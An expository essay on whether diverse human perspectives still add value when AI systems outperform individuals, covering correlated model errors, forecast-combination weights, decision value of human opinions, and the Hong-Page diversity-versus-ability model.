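# Does a diversity of perspectives remain valuable when AI systems are more capable than any individual human?

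## The question and its terms

A group working on a question has a diversity of perspectives when its members differ in evidence, methods, assumptions or values in ways that lead them to different answers. Philosophers of science, economists and political theorists have argued for decades that such groups are better at judgment and discovery than groups without these differences. They usually had in mind people of broadly similar ability. AI systems that outperform people at a growing range of intellectual work make the argument harder to defend, because if one source of answers is right more often than anyone else, it is no longer obvious what other views add.

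Suppose an AI answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, and a person does so 70% of the time. If they disagree on a question, the AI is more likely to be right. The value of the person's dissent depends on how often the person is right when the AI is wrong, which the two percentages don't determine.

If the AI gets 50 of 1,000 such questions wrong, and a person is right on 70% of those 50 and 70% of the rest, the two disagree on 320 questions. The AI is right on 285 of these and the person on 35. Someone who knows only that they disagree should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of an AI error from 5% to about 11%. That may be a reason to recheck the AI's answer, though not to switch to the person's, since rechecking all 320 answers would expose 35 of the AI's 50 mistakes. But if the person's 700 right answers all fall among the 950 that the AI also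 gets right, the AI is right in all 250 disagreements, and rechecking them would expose no mistakes. Disagreement would then be evidence that the AI is right, because all 50 of its mistakes are on questions where the two agree. A third person who is also right 70% of the time overall, but right on all 50 questions the AI gets wrong, would disagree with the AI on every one of its mistakes, so rechecking their disagreements would expose all 50.

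Some existing AI systems have scored this high. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on 75 graduate- to research-level problems in quantum field theory. The strongest models exceeded 95% accuracy, though even strong models still made mistakes in calculations and conventions.

Deference means adopting a better judge's answer in place of one's own. Ward (2016), in *Expert testimony, law and epistemic authority*, separates a weak form from a strong one. Under weak deference, an expert's opinion is one piece of evidence, weighted by the expert's reliability. Under strong deference, it replaces the layperson's own reasoning. Ward argues that only the weak form suits a court of law. A person who defers to the AI in the strong sense before answering the 1,000 questions will not disagree with it, so the 35 mistakes will go unnoticed.

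### Language models, ensembles and shared errors

Most of the AI systems discussed here are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. For example, a language model gives a high probability to "Paris" after the words "The capital of France is". Developers then train the model further to answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks.

An ensemble is a combined answer computed from several separate forecasts or models. If three forecasters put the chance of rain at 60%, 70% and 80%, their average of 70% is an ensemble forecast. A majority vote of three models on a multiple-choice question is also an ensemble. How much an ensemble improves accuracy depends on whether its members' errors are independent or correlated. Errors are independent when a mistake by one source makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. If three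 judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Errors are correlated when the sources go wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, like two students who learned from the same faulty textbook. If the three judges always err together, their majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one judge alone.

The classical guarantees for majority voting assume that voters err independently, but language models often fail on the same cases. This mismatch motivates *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026). Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The best model scored 90.5%. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%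 of the questions. The average model was right about 75% of the time, and 15 independent voters with that accuracy would have reached a correct majority on roughly 98% of questions. The majority vote fell far short of that because the models shared their mistakes. On a typical question, the models that failed picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency on a larger scale. Across 71 models and some 14,000 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

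For numerical estimates, the accuracy lost to correlated errors can be calculated. If *n* equally reliable estimates have errors with a pairwise correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different small models on rough numerical guesses had a correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, thirty guesses are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more would never raise the figure above 1.7. The degree of correlation can vary, however. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), ensembles selected for variety gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable ensembles on all ten benchmarks, though often by less than one percentage point.

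### "More capable than any individual human"

The phrase has at least three readings, and an argument for diversity that works under one of them can fail under another.

On the weakest reading, the AI is better on average, meaning that it is right more often than any person over some class of tasks. The significance of that claim depends almost entirely on which tasks are in the class. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics, on topics from fluid flow to black holes. These are "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher adapts a known technique to a new case, and each would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The best performer was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent, meaning a language model with software that lets it search the web and run calculations. It got 49 of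 the 50 right at an average cost of under $3 per problem, and 46 without web search. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the collection. Each agent ran through the problems only once, so a second run might shift the scores a little.

At first the team marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and after correction Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases. The first score had counted some disagreements with the specialists as errors by Astra. A figure such as "right 95% of the time" always comes from comparing the AI's answers with answers from another source. If Astra and a specialist had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to check.

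AI did much worse in the same year at a different class of tasks, open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public, with six days and $3,000 of model use to work on them. The agent did all of the engineering. The papers' original authors graded its two manuscripts 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. They knew that an AI had written them, and stronger models have come out since. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

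AI systems can make some research judgments as well as calculate. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) fixed the research problem in advance and had models decide only which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks for quick feedback and easy verification, but much ordinary work offers neither. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the everyday tasks of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that the group sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks lean towards tasks that are easy to grade. A claim that AI is "better on average" therefore usually refers to such tasks.

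Even when an AI does a task well, a less capable person can notice faults that it misses. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls such uneven ability "jagged". Mollick had Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reconstruct a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The result contained no major errors that Mollick could find, and would have taken people months to produce. But the first version was joyless, and its confident readings of the poems took no account of what Auden had said about them. The model had not identified any of these faults itself, though it fixed each one within minutes of being told about it.

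On a stronger reading, the AI is right on every question that any person gets right. This is the case of the 250 disagreements, in which dissent never catches a mistake. Something like this already happens between AI systems. Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems, and none of the other four agents solved the remaining one, so none of them could have corrected it. The specialist who wrote that problem did know the answer, because the task was to recover an equation from a curve and the specialist had started from the equation.

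Under containment, the third reading, even this advantage disappears, because the AI already has all the evidence and methods that the others have, so nobody can tell it anything new. But it may still use what it has incorrectly. On one of the physics problems, Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper on the web and took its starting data from there, although the problem specified different data. It did not make this mistake without web access. Owen and Bye report something similar about Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the human training method. It set out to implement the method but gave up after several discouraging experiments. So people whose knowledge an AI wholly contains might still be useful to it as checkers, if they do not make the same mistakes.

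All three readings compare the AI with one person at a time, but people working together are a harder standard. No single physicist could have matched Astra across the collection, but the contributors between them had supplied a solution to every problem in it, though some solutions were faulty. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI with whole research communities. Its agents read the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the researchers compared with the papers that the same communities published in 2026. The agents fell well short, more in developing concrete approaches than in finding the directions that people were working on. The benchmark scores resemblance, so an excellent proposal that no human group pursued would score nothing. It therefore shows that AI systems and human communities choose differently, but not which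 choose better. On well-posed problems, an AI can beat the whole community. Chandra and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which mathematicians had failed to settle for generations and AI has now solved.

### Which diversity, and for whom

Demographic variety, such as in age, sex or nationality, is distinct from diversity of perspectives. It may well bring different evidence and assumptions, but two economists from different continents who learned the same model from the same textbook can make the same bad forecast.

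Randomness can also look like diversity. A language model may answer the same question differently on two runs because its developers make its choice of words partly random. Averaging over many runs removes the random errors but not the consistent ones, since every run uses the same evidence and method. Specialisation is also distinct from a diversity of perspectives. An expert on black holes and an expert on fluid flow answer different questions, so their answers don't conflict. They offer diverse perspectives when they approach the same question in different ways.

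Such differences can exist among people, among AI systems, or between people and AI systems. Debates about AI often conflate the claim that diversity is valuable with the claim that human diversity is valuable. An argument that a capable AI needs a second opinion from a source with different blind spots supports the first claim, but it supports the second only if no other AI could provide that opinion, which is disputed.

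Some people hold that a variety of outlooks is good in itself, as a variety of languages or species might be. Whether they are right is a separate question from whether the less accurate party to a disagreement can contribute to the answer, since a person could say yes to either and no to the other.

Diversity can be useful to some and not to others. The AI may benefit if others' answers lead it to correct its own. The people who rely on it may benefit even when its answer doesn't change, because they can use disagreement to decide which answers to check before acting. Inquiry as a whole may benefit even if the individuals who take part are somewhat worse off. For example, it may be best for a young physicist's career to pursue whichever approach the most capable AI ranks first. But if every young physicist does so and the approach fails, nobody will have been working on the second-ranked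 approach.

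## When a less accurate source still adds information

The information a less accurate source adds is what it reveals about the truth to someone who already knows the more accurate source's answer. For simple kinds of question, we can calculate the exact amount with a little algebra.

### Weighting numerical estimates

Suppose an AI and a person each estimate a quantity, such as next year's inflation rate, and neither leans high or low on average. Let *a* be the typical size of the AI's errors (their standard deviation), *b* the typical size of the person's, and *r* the correlation between the two. If a combined estimate puts weight *w* on the person's figure and 1 − *w* on the AI's, its average squared error is

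(1 − *w*)²*a*² + *w*²*b*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rab*.

Plotted against *w*, this is a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at

*w* = (*a*² − *rab*) / (*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*).

The formula goes back to *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), in which Bates and Granger merged two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the mixture could have a lower squared error than either set. The denominator is the average squared gap between the two estimates, which is positive unless they always agree. The weight therefore has the same sign as the numerator, which is positive only if *r* is below *a*/*b*. A person whose errors are twice the size of the AI's should get a positive weight only if the correlation is below 0.5. If the errors are ten times the size, the correlation must be below 0.1.

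In the table, *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, so the AI alone has a squared error of 1 and the person alone has 9.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the person | Squared error of the best mix | Squared error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 2.05 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.6 | −0.125 | 0.90 | 3.40 |
| 0.9 | −0.37 | 0.37 | 3.85 |

When the errors are unrelated, giving the person's estimate a small weight removes a tenth of the squared error. When the errors have a correlation of exactly 1/3, the person's estimate adds nothing. If the AI's estimate is 1 too high, the person's is also 1 too high on average, and the same holds for any other error. The person's estimate is then the AI's estimate plus unrelated noise, so the difference between the two can't help correct the AI's error.

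When the correlation is above 1/3, the best weight on the person's estimate is negative. At a correlation of 0.6, whenever the AI is 1 too high, the person is 1.8 too high on average. The person tends to exaggerate the AI's error, so the AI has probably erred in the direction of the person's estimate. If the AI estimates 100 and the person 108, the AI's estimate is probably too high, and the best combined estimate is 99. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, also explain negative weights as using the worse forecast to judge how far to correct the better one.

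Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero when they combine forecasts. Radchenko and colleagues allowed some negative weights, but limited their size, when combining forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Compared with a plain average, their method improved forecasts by more than 10% for inflation, up to 20% for economic growth and more than 20% for unemployment. But they also found that negative weights are fragile, because they arise when forecasts are highly correlated, and a small error in the estimated correlation can then change the weights a lot.

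Several people whose typical error is three times the AI's can improve on its estimate more than one such person can. If nine of them make errors unrelated to one another's and to the AI's, their average is as accurate as the AI, and giving that average and the AI's estimate equal weight halves the squared error. But people also share mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, and still none with the AI's, no number of people could bring the squared error below 73% of the AI's own.

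### The diversity prediction theorem

The last column of the table bears on the economist Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem, which people often cite in favour of diverse groups. According to the theorem, the squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the true value is 100, the AI estimates 101 and the person estimates 97. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. The mean estimate is 99, and each estimate is 2 away from it, so the variance is 4. The squared error of the mean estimate is therefore 5 − 4 = 1.

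The theorem is an identity, so it holds for any group and any question. A group's average is therefore never worse than its typical member, and is strictly better whenever the members disagree, but it can be worse than the best member. Suppose an AI's errors have size 1, a person's have size 3, and the two are unrelated. Adding the person to the AI raises the average squared error from 1 to 5 but contributes only 2.5 of variance, so the pair's plain average has a squared error of 2.5, compared with 1 for the AI alone. A plain average of two sources with unrelated errors beats the better one only if the weaker one's errors are less than about 1.7 times as large.

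The identity also holds for weighted averages, which explains why giving a much weaker source a small weight can help even when giving it equal weight doesn't. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the average squared error is 1.8 and the variance is 0.9, so the combined estimate has a squared error of 0.9.

### Yes-or-no questions

Yes-or-no answers can be combined by weighted vote. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and Shapley and Grofman (1984) worked out the best weights for voters who err independently. Someone who is right with probability *p* should have a vote of weight log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of their odds of being right. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the odds. An AI that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1, and a person who is right 70% of the time has odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. It takes four such people, all disagreeing with the AI, to outvote it,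 because their combined odds are 29.6 to 1, while three have combined odds of only 12.7 to 1.

So with four people voting, the group should overrule the AI only when all four disagree with it. This happens on about 20 of every 1,000 questions. The people are right in about 12 of these cases and the AI in about 8, so the rule raises accuracy from 95% to about 95.4%. Giving all five voters an equal say would lower accuracy to about 90%. With ten independent people instead of four, and the right weights, it would rise to about 97%.

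Even if the group stops asking as soon as someone agrees with the AI, it needs about 1,470 human judgments to get four extra right answers, which may not be worth the effort. This would still count as complementarity by the usual standard, which is that a human-AI combination does better than either the human or the AI alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that this standard ignores both the size of a gain and what it takes to achieve it.

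A general policy of letting a single less accurate person overrule the AI is not justified, however correlated their mistakes are. An AI that gets 250 more questions right than the person must also be right in 250 more of their disagreements than the person is. The person's answer should override the AI's only if something else identifies cases where the person does better, such as the subject of the question, how sure each of them is, or which of them said "yes".

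### Information and decisions

For someone who already has the AI's answer, a person's answer is useful for at least one possible decision if it ever changes the probability of any possible truth. If it never does, it is worthless. This follows from the statistician David Blackwell's 1951 work on ranking sources of information by how well people can act on them. A source that is usually wrong can therefore still be useful, while one that is nearly always right is worthless if it only repeats the AI.

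The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected payoff of an ideal reasoner. The reasoner could always ignore the information and act as before, so the best way of using it must be at least as good as ignoring it. This guarantee holds only on average, so in the 8 cases out of 1,000 where four dissenters wrongly overrule the AI, the group would have done better not to ask them. The guarantee also assumes that the reasoner knows how often each combination of answers occurs with each possible correct answer, and that asking takes no time or money.

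Two sources that are each too weak to change a decision can sometimes change it together. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people, independently of each other. If only one of them is consulted and gives a positive verdict, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both are consulted and both verdicts are positive, it is 83.1%. If treatment is justified only above 50%, then it takes both positive verdicts to justify it.

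More often, the person's information exists but doesn't change the decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that the value of consulting a person equals the expected loss from sticking with the AI's preferred action after hearing their opinion. If no opinion the person might give would change the best action, consulting them has no value, however much it improves the probability estimates.

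If the 95% AI and the 70% person err independently, the AI has about an 11% chance of being wrong when they disagree and about a 2% chance when they agree. Both are below 50%, so the AI's answer is always the better choice, and the person's opinion doesn't help in choosing between "yes" and "no." But it can help in deciding whether to recheck the AI's answer. Suppose an error costs $100 and a recheck, which always reveals the truth, costs $8. Without the person, rechecking isn't worthwhile, and the AI's 50 errors in 1,000 answers cost $5,000. With the person, it is worthwhile to recheck only the 320 disagreements. Those rechecks cost $2,560 and the 15 remaining errors cost $1,500, for a total of $4,060. The person's opinion would have no value if a recheck cost $15, because rechecking would never be worthwhile, or if it cost $1, because rechecking would always be worthwhile.

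Shah and colleagues tested the distinction on 500 chest X-rays, using an existing AI model and five radiologists who each looked for five conditions. Across these 25 pairings of a radiologist with a condition, the radiologists' opinions improved the model's probability estimates on average. When a missed disease and a false alarm were treated as equally bad, the opinions that improved predictions more also tended to be more useful for the decision. When a false alarm was treated as five times as bad as a missed disease, it was best to act on a disease only if its probability exceeded five-sixths, and few opinions could move the estimate across that threshold. In 18 of the 25 pairings, no opinion changed the best action. Even among the tenth of cases in which radiologist and model disagreed most, about 97% of the opinions had no value for the decision.

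The difference matters for a hospital that can afford only some human reviews. With equal costs and enough time to review a tenth of the images, choosing cases by their expected value for the decision gained about twice as much as choosing them by expected added information, which was only slightly better than choosing at random. The test favours the radiologists in one respect, because the "truth" for each of them was the majority opinion of the other four. A mistake common to radiologists would therefore have counted as correct, and a model that avoided it would have been marked wrong.

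### Testing experts for added information

A statistical test can show whether experts know something that an algorithm doesn't, which comparing their accuracy cannot. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that pairs cases with identical algorithm inputs and swaps the expert's two verdicts. If the expert knows nothing beyond those inputs, a swap is as likely to improve the verdicts as to worsen them. If swaps usually make the verdicts worse, the expert was telling apart cases that no algorithm with those inputs could distinguish.

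They applied the test to 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The doctors' decisions about whom to admit were right 55% of the time, judged by whether the patient later needed urgent treatment, died or had to come back. Admitting everyone who scored above 7 on a standard risk score, calculated from nine facts about the patient, would have been right 79% of the time. That comparison puts the doctors at a disadvantage because they were deliberately cautious. They admitted 99% of the patients who needed it, while the rule would have admitted 73%. But a more cautious rule, admitting everyone with a score above 1, would still have been right slightly more often than the doctors and would have admitted 98% of the patients who needed it.

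Even so, the doctors added information. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. The other swaps made no difference, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), the same team grouped patients by risk score and found that the doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes within most of the groups.

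The doctors could examine and question their patients, while the score does not even account for whether a patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. The result is strong evidence that a person with extra information can help a more accurate algorithm, but weak evidence about an AI that reads the whole medical record and questions the patient itself. The doctors' advantage may have come from information such an AI would also have.

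In a second set of tests, the people had no extra evidence. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, compared radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung from X-rays alone. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms marked 148 patients, nearly 30% of the sample, as having the condition, and the radiologists could tell some of the healthy patients in this group from the sick. One radiologist correctly cleared 43% of the healthy patients in this group while still identifying 84% of the sick ones.

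How useful the radiologist's opinion was depends on the decision. The published rates correspond to 106 sick and 42 healthy patients, so the algorithms were right on 106 of the 148 and this radiologist on 107. Of the 35 patients the radiologist cleared, 18 were healthy and 17 were sick. The radiologist's "no" therefore lowered the chance of disease from 72% to 49%, which is a lot of information. But if missing a collapsed lung is even 10% worse than a false alarm, 49% is still high enough to treat the patient as sick, so the opinion doesn't change that decision, though it might still justify a second scan.

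The same paper includes a non-medical task, in which people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The best-prepared people were right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a model using 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The people's guesses still predicted the outcome among groups that the model rated alike. They had presumably seen something in the photographs that the 33 features left out, so a model that worked from the images themselves might have gained less from their guesses.

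### Overlap and double counting

The AI and the person often rely on some of the same evidence, and whoever combines their answers has to account for this. Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of what happens when the person combines the answers and doesn't account for the shared evidence correctly. In the model there are many separate clues, such as test results, past cases and a patient's appearance. The AI and the person each have some of these clues, and each averages their own to form an estimate. A more capable AI has more clues. Overlap is the fraction of the AI's clues that the person also has.

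An ideal reasoner who knows which evidence they share with the AI can avoid counting it twice. Access to the AI always helps such a person, and the pair does better than the AI alone unless the AI already has every clue the person has (the case of containment). Real people often treat two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence, a mistake known as correlation neglect. A doctor who sees a shadow on an X-ray, and then learns that the AI has also flagged the patient, may feel much surer than before, although the AI's flag was based on the same shadow.

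In the model, this mistake limits how capable the AI can be before the person should leave the judgment to it. The following figures come from the model's formulas, assuming the person's clues carry as much information as general background knowledge. With an overlap of 10%, the AI-assisted person beats both the AI alone and the unassisted person until the AI has about 5.7 times as much information as the person. With an overlap of 45%, the limit falls to about 1.5 times. With an overlap of 67%, the combination is best only while the AI has between 0.68 and 1.1 times as much information as the person. A weaker AI makes the person's judgments worse, and a stronger one does better alone. With an overlap above 75%, the combination is not best at any level of AI capability.

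Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap should stay roughly constant as AI improves, if the AI keeps drawing on the same pool of evidence. People would then already have about the same share of its new clues. If so, better models will be more capable but won't reduce double counting, and a person who never learns to discount the duplicates will eventually just make the AI's estimates worse. The person in the model doesn't discount them at all and never improves, which is probably too pessimistic for a professional who works with the same system every day. The person's clues also keep their value, because the failure is in how the person combines them with the AI's. A program that weighted both estimates correctly would avoid it.

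### When the weights are uncertain

The most serious practical objection to using a much weaker source is that the right weights depend on the error correlation, which nobody knows exactly. In the example of the AI and the person with errors of size 1 and 3, someone who assumes the errors are unrelated will give the person a weight of 0.1 and expect the squared error to fall from 1 to 0.9. If the correlation is really 0.6, the squared error rises to 1.22. Someone who assumes a correlation of 0.6 will use a weight of −0.125 and also expect 0.9, but will end up with 1.41 if the errors are unrelated. The possible gain is 0.1 in each case, while the possible losses are 0.22 and 0.41.

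If the correlation is known only to lie between 0 and 0.6, no nonzero weight on the second source is certain to help. Any positive weight does harm at the top of the range, and any negative weight does harm at the bottom. Byun and Wilder (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. Their decision-maker is a person who is unsure how good an AI is, but the algebra is the same for someone who trusts the AI and is unsure about a person. If the decision-maker knows exactly how both sources relate to the truth, any new information in the second source is useful. Otherwise, a gain is certain only when the errors are uncorrelated, negatively correlated, or positively correlated below some limit. That limit is higher if the first source is less accurate or the second is sure to track the truth more closely, so it is low when an excellent AI is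 paired with a source of doubtful quality.

A record of past questions, with both sets of answers and the truth, can narrow the uncertainty, but weights estimated from a record contain errors. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, shows that these errors can make an "optimal" combination less accurate than a plain average, or than one of the original forecasts. In the simplest case, the added squared error is the variance of the estimated weight multiplied by the average squared gap between the two forecasts. This added error cancels the whole benefit of combining when the typical error in the weight is as large as the weight itself, which for the person with a weight of 0.1 means a typical error of 0.1.

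The length of record needed grows quickly as the AI's advantage in accuracy increases. If the errors are unrelated and roughly bell-shaped, the number of past questions needed to break even is about (*b*/*a*)². That is around 10 if the person's errors are three times the AI's, around 100 if they are ten times as large, and around 10,000 if they are a hundred times as large. The possible benefit shrinks at the same rate, from a tenth of the squared error to a hundredth and then a ten-thousandth. Developers often replace AI models, and a record collected with one may be a poor guide to the next.

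Economic forecasters have faced the same problem for decades. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes the "forecast combination puzzle", the repeated finding that simple combinations do better in practice than sophisticated ones. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that methods that ignore correlations have tended to beat those that try to estimate them. These shortcuts work well when the forecasters are about equally good, because the best weights are then close to equal. They work poorly for combining an AI with a much less accurate person. A plain average gives the person far too much weight, and ignoring a correlation of 0.6 produces the error of 1.22. Without a good record, the safest weight on the person's estimate is zero, though a large disagreement may still be a reason to check the AI's estimate.

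## Diversity against ability in the search for solutions

The best-known argument that diversity can matter more than ability is about searches in which people improve one another's solutions, rather than combine separate answers with a formula or a vote. Much intellectual work proceeds this way. For example, an engineer starts with one design for a battery, tries a change, keeps it if the battery improves, and hands the result to a colleague. The colleague may be worse at designing batteries and still know a useful change that the engineer never tried.

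### The Hong-Page model

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page reported a simulation in which a team of randomly chosen problem solvers did better than a team of the best individual performers. The possible solutions to a problem are 2,000 points on a ring, each with a random height between 1 and 100, and higher points are better solutions. A problem solver, or agent, is an ordered list of three different step sizes. If step sizes run from 1 to 12, there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 such lists.

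An agent tries its steps in order, moving whenever the point that many places ahead is higher, and stops when none of its steps leads to a higher point. In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues follow an agent with the steps 3, 8 and 2 that starts at point 1,987. Point 1,990 is lower, so it stays. Point 1,995 is higher, so it moves there. Its next steps lead to points 1,997, 1,998 and, past the end of the ring, 3. All three are lower, so it stops at point 1,995, which has a height of 82. An agent's ability is its average stopping height over all 2,000 starting points.

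The agents in a group search in relay. The first goes as high as it can, the second starts where the first stopped, and so on round the group until none of them can get any higher. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 random landscapes. The nine best agents reached an average height of 92.53, and nine random agents reached 94.82. The random group did better on 97.6% of the landscapes.

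The best agents lose because they resemble one another. On any one landscape, a few steps happen to lead to high points, and the best agents have those steps. On one of the landscapes that Grim and colleagues list, all nine of the best agents had steps of both 4 and 12, and the whole group used only five different steps. In *Landscapes and Bandits*, Huang found that a typical group of the best agents covers about 6 of the 12 steps, while a typical random group covers about 11. A group stops when none of its steps leads to a higher point, so a group with eleven steps usually stops higher up than a group with six.

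The relay also protects the group from its weaker members. A bad estimate worsens a plain average, but in the relay the group ignores any suggestion of a lower point, because everyone can see the heights. The group therefore benefits from a weak member's good ideas without being harmed by the bad ones. The assumption that everyone can see the heights is generous. It suits a computer program whose speed can be measured much better than it suits an economic policy.

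Huang added random error to the heights that the agents see. This gives similar agents an advantage, because several of them visit the same point and their average reading of its height is more accurate. Even so, random groups won on a wider range of landscapes with errors than without.

### When the best group wins

On Hong and Page's landscapes, the height of a point doesn't help predict the height of its neighbours, and success on one landscape doesn't predict success on the next. All the best agents on one landscape had steps of 4 and 12, but none of the best agents on the next had either. Grim and colleagues suggest that such agents are lucky rather than expert, since an expert should also do well on new problems of the same kind.

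To make expertise possible, they smoothed the landscapes by setting random heights only at irregular intervals and joining them with straight lines, which gave the ring slopes and valleys. The smoothness factor is roughly the average interval between those heights. Holman and colleagues, whose team included some of the same researchers, then measured whether skill carries over by correlating agents' performance on one half of the ring with their performance on the other.

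| Smoothness | Correlation between the two halves | Better group in a relay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 0.09 | random |
| 1 | 0.78 | random |
| 2 | 0.93 | random |
| 3 | 0.95 | random |
| 4 | 0.96 | about equal |
| 10 | 0.94 | best |
| 20 | 0.93 | best |

Above a smoothness of 4, the nine best agents score slightly higher than the random group. At a smoothness of 6, they scored 0.760 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the random group scored 0.756. Nearly all of the best agents now have steps of 1 and 12. A step of 1 lets an agent climb any slope to its top, and a step of 12 gives it the best chance of crossing a valley. About one random group in seven lacks at least one of these steps, which is probably part of why random groups score lower.

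The table shows that diversity can win even where agents have real skill. At a smoothness of 2 or 3, random groups still win, although performance on one half of the ring predicts performance on the other almost perfectly. The outcome depends on whether the steps the best agents share are enough for the landscape, which isn't guaranteed even when their skill carries over.

A larger pool of methods restores the advantage of diversity. At a smoothness of 8, the best agents outperform random groups when steps range from 1 to 12, but random groups do better when steps range from 1 to 24. Grim and colleagues found that, roughly, random groups win when the largest available step is at least three times the smoothness. This is because the best agents still use similar sets of a few good steps, while random agents use steps from across the larger pool.

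How a group works together also affects which group does best. In a tournament, all the agents start from the same point at once, the group moves to the highest point any of them reached, and they all start again from there. This favours random groups, and mixed groups even more. Holman and colleagues found that replacing one member of a random group with a top agent improved its tournament results at every level of smoothness. In relays on smoother landscapes, the best groups consisted mostly of top agents with one or two random members. But in groups of only three, the top agents won under most settings, because three random agents cannot cover many steps.

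Experiments with people also suggest that no single way of working is best. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compared groups whose members built on one another's solutions, one after another, with groups whose members worked separately and kept the best result. The better method depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem.

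### The theorem and its critics

Hong and Page also published a theorem, and Page later wrote that its truth was no more in dispute than 1 + 1 = 2. Its four main assumptions are that no agent ever makes a solution worse, that no agent finds the best solution from every starting point, that some agent in the pool can improve any solution that is not yet the best, and that one agent is better on average than every other agent. The theorem states that, under these assumptions, a random group beats a group of the best agents for some group size.

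Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objected that the theorem comes close to restating its assumptions. The theorem lets the same agent appear in a group many times. Suppose there are six kinds of agent, with unlimited copies of each. Fifty agents drawn at random will almost certainly include all six. The best fifty out of ten thousand will all be copies of the best agent. Because copies get stuck in the same places, fifty of them do no better than one. So the theorem compares all six kinds with one kind, after assuming that all six together always succeed and that one alone sometimes fails.

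Thompson, a mathematician, also found that the theorem was false as first stated, because it allowed two solutions to be equally good. Agents can then move between the two without ever improving. The problem is easy to fix, and Grim and colleagues note that Page had already made an assumption that does so.

*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) proves the theorem's main conclusion in a few lines, without copies or probability. The assumption about copies makes a team of geniuses look weak, because a million copies of Einstein can do no more than one. Real people, and copies of an AI model, could divide the work. Romaniega also proves an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", in which agents can disagree and undo one another's moves, and a capable group whose members agree on many cases outperforms a more varied group whose members are slightly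 less reliable. Romaniega doesn't claim that either theorem applies to society, but the pair shows that a small change in the assumptions reverses the conclusion.

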